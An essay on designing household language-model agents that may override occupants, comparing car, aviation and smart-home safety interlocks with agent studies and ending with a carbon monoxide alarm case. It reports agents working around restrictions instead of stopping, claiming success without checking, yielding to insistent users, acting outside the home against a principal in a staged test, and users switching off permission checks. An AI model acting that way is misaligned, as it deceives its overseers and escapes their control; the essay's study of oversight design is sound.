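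Agents sometimes fail because of the software around the model, which often confirms only that it has received a command. In SimuHome, as on real smart-home platforms, an agent that schedules an action receives confirmation that the schedule exists but no report on whether the action later succeeds. When Seo and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to review and correct its own schedules, it repaired at most 18.5% of its failures on one kind of task and none on another. When it got immediate notice that a command had failed, it recovered in 55 to 67% of cases.

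That result suggests a remedy that does not require a better model. The software can read the device's state after each command and let the agent say "the heater is off" only if the heater reports that it is off. If there is no reading, the agent should say that it sent the command but cannot tell whether it worked, so that the woman on her way to work would at least know she needed to check. Even a correct reading can miss a problem, since a smart plug can report that it is on while the lamp plugged into it has a dead bulb.

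## Which lessons carry over to language-model agents

Most of what designers know about overriding people comes from machines that do one thing, such as braking or holding a temperature. A household agent may operate a heater, a lock and a shopping account within the same minute, so a lesson learned from a simpler machine may not hold for it. The earlier cases also differ a good deal from each other:

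| Case | Time for the person to respond | Detection | Who a wrong decision can hurt | Can anyone undo a false intervention? | Manual override | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas Flight 72 | Under 2 seconds | One faulty unit misled the computers | Everyone on board | The dive, but not the injuries | Too late to help | At least 110 passengers injured |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Minutes | Relied on one sensor | Everyone on board | Only if the crew understood it | Available, but Boeing had not told crews about the system | Two fatal crashes |
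| Steering protection (simulator) | A second or two | Good for cars alongside, poor for some other hazards | Occupants and other road users | Not after a crash | With a stiff wheel, but not with cancelled steering | Blocking worked best, except for hazards the system could not detect |
| Emergency braking | About a second | Weaker in the dark and at high speed | Occupants, pedestrians, the car behind | Usually | In most cars | About half as many rear-end crashes |
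| Seat belt interlock | No hurry | Mistook bags for passengers | Mostly the unbelted person | Within seconds | None intended, but owners found ways round it | Belt use doubled, then fell, and Congress banned the requirement |
| Alcohol lockout for all drivers | No hurry, except in an emergency | Not yet accurate enough | Sober drivers, or other road users | Usually | Undecided | No rule yet |
| EU speed assistance | Seconds | Misreads some changes of limit | Mostly people outside the car | Yes | Always | Simulator drivers liked gentle speed control better than beeps |
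| Attention monitoring | Seconds | Short glances and a raised phone defeated it | Mostly other road users | Usually | The driver can take over | Three deaths in two crashes |
| Locked thermostat | Hours | Xcel knew about the shortage but not about the people indoors | Everyone at home | The heat, but perhaps not an illness | Removed | Complaints, then a promise that customers can always opt out |
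| Stove guard | Minutes | Timers are poor, heat sensors better | The cook and the neighbours | If the cook can reset it | A reset that some people cannot manage | Nobody knows how many fires it has prevented |

The force of an intervention explains little about how well it turned out. Emergency braking is about the most forceful thing a car does to its driver, yet few drivers switch it off. The seat-belt interlock only stopped a parked car from starting, and it lasted 14 months. The table has no row for household agents because one could fit in almost any row, depending on what someone asks it to do.

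### Override when the person has no time

A car is allowed to brake by itself because the driver is too slow to prevent the crash and the car is fast enough. Household agents rarely meet either condition, because few dangers at home arrive within a second and a language model can take longer to respond than a person takes to cross the room.

An agent usually has time to ask, and a designer can work out how much:

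time to wait for an answer = time until the harm − time the agent needs to decide − time the action needs to work

In the HomeLoop simulation, a pan caught fire 170 seconds after the alarm. Suppose the power has to be off a minute before that, at 110 seconds, for the pan to cool in time. A model that takes 10 seconds to decide leaves the occupant 100 seconds to answer, while one that takes 100 seconds, as GPT-5.1 did on its hardest household requests, leaves only 10.

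When seconds do count, a sensor and a switch should act without waiting for a model, and the agent can explain afterwards. The more common problem at home is that nobody answers, because the occupant is asleep, in the garden or out. The lesson therefore carries over in part. An agent may act alone if it has asked, nobody has answered in time and the harm would be serious, but it will usually have time to ask.

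### Rare dangers produce many false interventions

This lesson follows from arithmetic and holds for any imperfect detector, so it applies fully to language-model agents. The problem may be worse for an agent, which may check for dozens of things where an alcohol sensor checks for one.

Suppose an agent watches for 20 kinds of danger. Each kind occurs once every 50 years, and the agent falsely reports each kind once every 1,000 days. The household then has a real danger about every two and a half years and a false report about every seven weeks. Even if the agent misses no real dangers, only about 5% of its reports are correct.

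Carmakers and regulators can estimate such figures from millions of trips, but the error rates of household agents in ordinary homes are mostly unmeasured. Researchers fill benchmark scenes with hazards and ambiguous requests to make the tests informative, so benchmarks don't measure these rates. A model that is wrong in 2% of difficult scenes could be wrong far less often, or more often, over a year of routine requests such as dimming the lights.

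Unlike the alcohol sensor, an agent can ask when it is unsure, and a mistaken question does much less harm than a mistaken shut-off. Asking helps only if people read the question before they answer it.

### What a permission prompt is worth

The best evidence on which lessons carry over to language-model agents comes from programmers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It traditionally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of those prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

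Most of the commands were probably safe, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. To find out whether people read the prompts, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

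Anthropic published these results to justify making that automated check the default, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where nothing of their own was at risk. People may be more careful about their own front door. The 89% also covers only dangerous commands, and a household would notice how often the check blocked safe ones. Still, the decline during a session is hard to explain except by people paying less attention, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

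Users treated whole plans differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude set out before starting work. Many of those rejections were probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that people had read the plans. This supports the approach of IoTGPT, the experimental home agent that presents a complete routine for approval. If an agent asks about every lamp, occupants get used to saying yes and may approve unlocking the door out of habit.

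People also supervise agents by interrupting them. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but interrupted it more often when something looked wrong. For a home agent, this makes a reliable "stop" command more valuable than frequent requests for confirmation. But people can interrupt an agent only while they are watching it, and much of a household agent's appeal is that they don't have to.

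### Intrusive lockouts get bypassed

Owners defeated the seat belt interlock because the car was theirs, the lock bothered them on every trip, and cutting one wire disabled it permanently. A household agent meets all of these conditions. Coders have already done the same with their agents. Anthropic found that 62% of users had ever turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

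Occupants of a home can also try to get round a refusal by arguing with the agent, which no car owner could do. Some models in the SayDo experiment gave way to a user who merely insisted. Cutting a wire takes some skill and a few minutes, whereas anyone can say "I know what I'm doing", including a child or an abusive partner.

An occupant's argument should sometimes change the agent's decision. If the agent mistakes steam for smoke and the occupant says that the shower is running, that is new information, which the agent may be able to check against the humidity in the bathroom. But people can make up facts to get their way, so for the few actions that could kill someone, the agent should also require a confirming sensor reading.

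A bypass can be part of a system working as intended, as when the agent declines to raise the heating and the occupant turns the dial by hand. Bypassing does harm when it is permanent, like the knot in the seat belt, or when it removes protection from somebody else.

The lesson carries over to language-model agents, and it applies to the agent as well as the occupant. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's October report that when Claude could not complete a task as given, it sometimes worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A limit on a household agent therefore has to withstand persistence from both the occupant and the agent.

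### People need to predict the machine

When the steering wheel stiffens, a driver has to decide immediately whether to give way or resist, and can only decide well if they know what the car is doing. The 737 MAX crews did not know what their aircraft were doing, whereas the drivers in Muslim and Itoh's study had a month to get used to a system that always responded to the same situation in the same way.

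Occupants need to predict an agent for the same reason, so the lesson transfers. But they cannot learn an agent's behaviour by repetition, as those drivers did, because the agent may handle the same sentence differently from one day to the next, and the manufacturer may replace the model overnight. One model in the PromptShield Home pilot changed nearly all its decisions on a second run.

A language-model agent can make up for some of this by explaining itself. A car has no time to tell the driver why it is steering back, but an agent can announce that it is about to turn off the stove because the pan has been smoking for a minute. The explanation helps if it is true and the agent gives it before acting. Some agents report success without checking, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on what they tell people.

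Designers could also make only the important actions predictable. Everybody in the house should know what an agent will do with the door locks, the stove and the telephone, and those responses should be few and should not change without notice. Occupants don't need to foresee exactly how it will set the lights for a film.

### Return control only to someone able to take it

Handing control of a car back to its driver is dangerous because somebody has to steer at every moment, and a driver who has been looking elsewhere may need seven seconds or more to understand the traffic. This lesson does not generally carry over to homes, because most household tasks don't need constant control. If an agent stops managing the heating, the boiler stays at its last setting and the occupant can check it after dinner.

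An agent that stops partway through a task should, like a moving car, finish the task or make the situation safe before handing over. A kitchen robot that gives up while holding a pot of boiling water has to put the pot down before it asks for help. An agent that has cancelled one hotel and not yet booked another should tell the traveller immediately.

A slower version of the problem, in which people forget how to run equipment they have left to an agent, may matter more over the years. After two winters of leaving the boiler to an agent, a household may not remember how to work it if the internet fails. Even a professional may struggle, like the Swedish care worker who could not restart a guarded stove.

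### Consent before a lock

People can consent to a restriction only if someone can tell them what it is. Xcel defended its thermostat lock by saying that customers had agreed to it. That defence was weak in practice, but it was at least possible, because the company could have told customers in one sentence that on rare days they would be unable to change the temperature for a few hours.

A language-model agent's possible actions can't all be described in advance. Someone who agrees that it may "keep the home safe" could be agreeing to let it turn off a burner, lock out a guest or phone the police. The lesson about advance consent therefore carries over only in part, since people can consent beforehand to particular locks and kinds of action but not to whatever the agent judges best.

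Consent matters most when the agent acts outside the home. A thermostat can only make people too hot, but an agent with a phone line and a bank card can call a neighbour, order a new boiler or report someone to the authorities. Turning the agent off afterwards does not undo these actions.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers had a fictional version of the company's chief executive reject a safety concern that Claude had raised. Claude kept raising the concern and helped an employee report it. The researchers designed the scenario to produce such a conflict, so it is poor evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use. In a home, an agent this willing to report problems could mistake dialogue in a television drama for a real event and report the family.

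A sensible set-up would include asking the household whom the agent may phone and when, how much it may spend, and whether it may tell anyone outside what happens indoors. By default, it should not share what happens indoors except in emergencies. Guests and children will not have answered these questions, which is a reason to keep the permissions narrow and to tell visitors what the agent can do.

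### One agent for the household or one for each person

Two people in a home who want different things could each have an agent or share one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these arrangements in simulations. None took place in a home, but one set of scenarios comes close. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 people ordered food or booked a trip together, and one person made a specific request, such as having only a side dish. The researchers checked whether the final order respected that request.

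A single agent that served everyone honoured the request about twice as often as a team of agents that each served one person and could message each other. Teams whose agents could not communicate rarely honoured it. The pattern held for all four models in this test.

In 94 to 99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that made the final order or booking. But that agent had the message in its context when it acted in only 47 to 67% of runs. The result followed the request 56 to 68% of the time when the message was in context, compared with 19 to 36% when it was not.

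Agents also undid one another's work. In 65 to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent changed the order against the person's request, for instance by removing an item the person had asked for. Instructions not to override others helped somewhat but did not stop this.

A simple check outside the models helped more. Paliskara and colleagues repeated runs in which Claude teams had failed, this time with software that blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages. The request survived in 73% of these runs with Claude Opus 5 and 62% with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 46% and 30% when the runs were repeated without changes. Letting only one lead agent check out was no better than repeating the runs without changes.

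The study's other scenarios were less clear-cut. In one, where agents booked urgent appointments at a clinic, separate agents did better than a single shared agent once they had better instructions. The advantage of sharing an agent therefore depends on how well the separate agents are instructed to cooperate.

For a home, the results favour one agent that takes requests from everybody. But one agent usually means one account, and the account holder could have the agent favour their wishes or tell them what others have asked for. A shared agent would need to take instructions from each occupant independently of who holds the account. Where people bring their own agents, the hub that connects the devices could refuse an agent's command until that agent has seen what the other occupants want. A bad result would also be easier to fix with a thermostat than with a food order, since anyone who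 dislikes the temperature can change it.

### A request to silence a carbon monoxide alarm

At eleven at night, a man asks his household agent to silence a carbon monoxide alarm. It has gone off several times this week, he feels fine, and his children are asleep. Carbon monoxide is a poisonous gas with no colour or smell, which boilers, stoves and engines give off when fuel burns incompletely.

The agent should first use the alarm's own signal, instead of guessing from the noise, to find out whether the alarm is reporting an emergency or a fault. Alarms also chirp when the battery is low or the sensor has worn out, and then the man needs a new battery or a new alarm.

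He has some reason to doubt it. NFPA, the US fire-safety association, counts 82,245 carbon monoxide incidents that fire departments attended in 2023. Separately, it counts 79,051 alarm malfunctions and 79,286 activations where crews found no gas. On these figures, about 34% of the cases were real. The true share may be higher, because gas can clear before a crew arrives.

A one-in-three chance is more than enough. If silencing a real alarm is 100 times as harmful as sending the family outside for nothing, the cost rule from the steering experiments puts the threshold at about 1%. The man's confidence should hardly change the one-in-three estimate, because he can't see or smell the gas, whereas a driver may see a hazard that the car has missed. According to UL's *Carbon Monoxide Alarm Considerations for Code Authorities*, the test for alarms assumes an amount in the blood that may cause only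 a slight headache or no symptoms. At higher levels people become confused, so their instructions may become less reliable as the danger increases.

The agent also cannot tell how long he has. According to ICC's *Carbon Monoxide Alarm Field Study*, the American standard requires an alarm to sound within 60 to 240 minutes at 70 parts per million, but within 4 to 15 minutes at 400. ANSI, which sells the standard, explains that alarms should sound before people lose the ability to react. There is time to walk out, but not for a long discussion. The manual for one common alarm, reproduced in ManualsHive's *Carbon Monoxide Alarm Procedure*, warns that a second alarm within six minutes of a reset means a high level of gas.

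Obeying the man would take the warning away from his children. Security Sales & Integration's *Disconnecting Alarm Proves Fatal for Roslyn Heights, N.Y., Family* describes a doctor in New York state who had disconnected a detector because it sounded so often. Six of his relatives and friends later died in their sleep when the heating and cooling system malfunctioned.

Refusing keeps the alarm on, but if the agent does nothing more, the occupant may pull out the battery. So the agent also has to tell the occupant why it won't help and what to do instead.

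**Asking** is the agent's best tool for most requests, but a poor one here. The agent should ask whether everyone is outside rather than whether he has a headache, since feeling well proves little and going through the symptoms uses up time.

When a carbon monoxide alarm sounds, the *Carbon Monoxide Fact Sheet* from CPSC, the US consumer product regulator, tells people to go outside at once and not to look for the source. Opening windows and doors can lower the level significantly, according to an alarm manual on ManualsOnline, but someone who goes from room to room doing this stays in the gas for longer. Fresh air can also stop the alarm while the boiler is still faulty, and the family may then go back to bed. An agent that controls motorised windows can open them while people leave. It should not run the heating fan, which could spread the gas. Alarm.com, a home-security company, explains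 in *Does Alarm.com shut off the thermostat* that its system turns off both heating and fan by default for this reason.

CPSC recommends calling for help once people are outside. The man should call if he can, because he can tell the dispatcher how many people are there and how they feel. The agent should call if nobody confirms within a minute that they are out and have called.

The hardest case is when he tells the agent not to call and stays indoors. The agent should call anyway, because his children have not accepted the risk, he may be confused, and a mistaken call would waste only a fire crew's trip. This is one of the few times an agent should act outside the home against an occupant's instructions, and the household should learn about this exception when they install the agent.

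Wasted trips can burden a fire department. In *Carbon Monoxide Alarm Activations*, Leer recalls that Chicago's fire department answered about 3,500 alarms in 48 hours in December 1994, when a weather pattern trapped exhaust gases near the ground. Only three people went to hospital. Standards bodies then made alarms less prone to sound needlessly. A million agents that called the fire department at the first chirp could recreate the problem, so the decision to call should depend on the alarm's emergency signal and never on a model's impression that it heard beeping.

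### What to fix in hardware and what to leave to the model

Most of the right response to the man's request needs no language model:

| Decision | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing the alarm | A button on the alarm, for a few minutes at most | Other people depend on it, and someone has to go to the device |
| Turning off the boiler and fan | A direct link from the alarm | The right response is nearly always the same |
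| Restarting the boiler | A person, by hand | The gas clears before anyone has repaired the fault |
| Opening the front door from inside | The lock itself | Everyone must be able to leave |
| Explaining the alarm and getting people out | The model | It can adapt to a child, a visitor or someone with dementia |
| Deciding whom else to phone, and what to tell them | The model, within permissions | It depends on who is at home and who lives nearby |

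A fixed limit works well when a sensor measures the danger directly, the right response rarely varies, and a mistake could kill someone. Judgement is better when circumstances matter and people can correct the result. For example, a boiler's built-in rules don't cover getting a neighbour to help an elderly woman who is standing outside in her nightdress at −10°C.

Existing products already divide the work roughly this way. According to Google's *Silence Nest Protect*, people can silence an alarm by phone only within a few feet of the one that sounded. After silencing a carbon monoxide alarm three times by phone, they have to press the button on the device. The guidance is inconsistent about whether a very high level of gas blocks the button too. An agent that could silence the alarm from anywhere would remove the need to be nearby, which is the only check the design clearly has.

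Fixed rules can also fail or conflict with each other. Google's *Learn about Emergency Shutoff* describes a link that turns off fuel-burning heating during a carbon monoxide emergency and leaves it off until someone restarts it. The link depends on the internet, so it can fail when the router does. A separate rule keeps the house from freezing, and on a cold enough night it restarts the heating while the carbon monoxide alarm is still sounding. This protects the pipes but endangers anyone still inside. A designer who had compared the two rules might have given the alarm priority, or at least warned the occupants that the heating was coming back on.

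A fixed feature can also be wrong in every home at once. According to CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014), Nest Labs recalled about 440,000 alarms because of a feature that let people silence some alerts by waving an arm. Movement near the alarm during a fire could have delayed the warning. Nobody had reported an injury. The company disabled the feature with a remote update, which reached only alarms connected to the internet.

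A shout could wrongly silence a voice-controlled alarm, much as a wave could silence the earlier one. Neither the occupant's voice nor the agent's commands should therefore be able to change the limit, but the manufacturer should keep a secure way to correct it.
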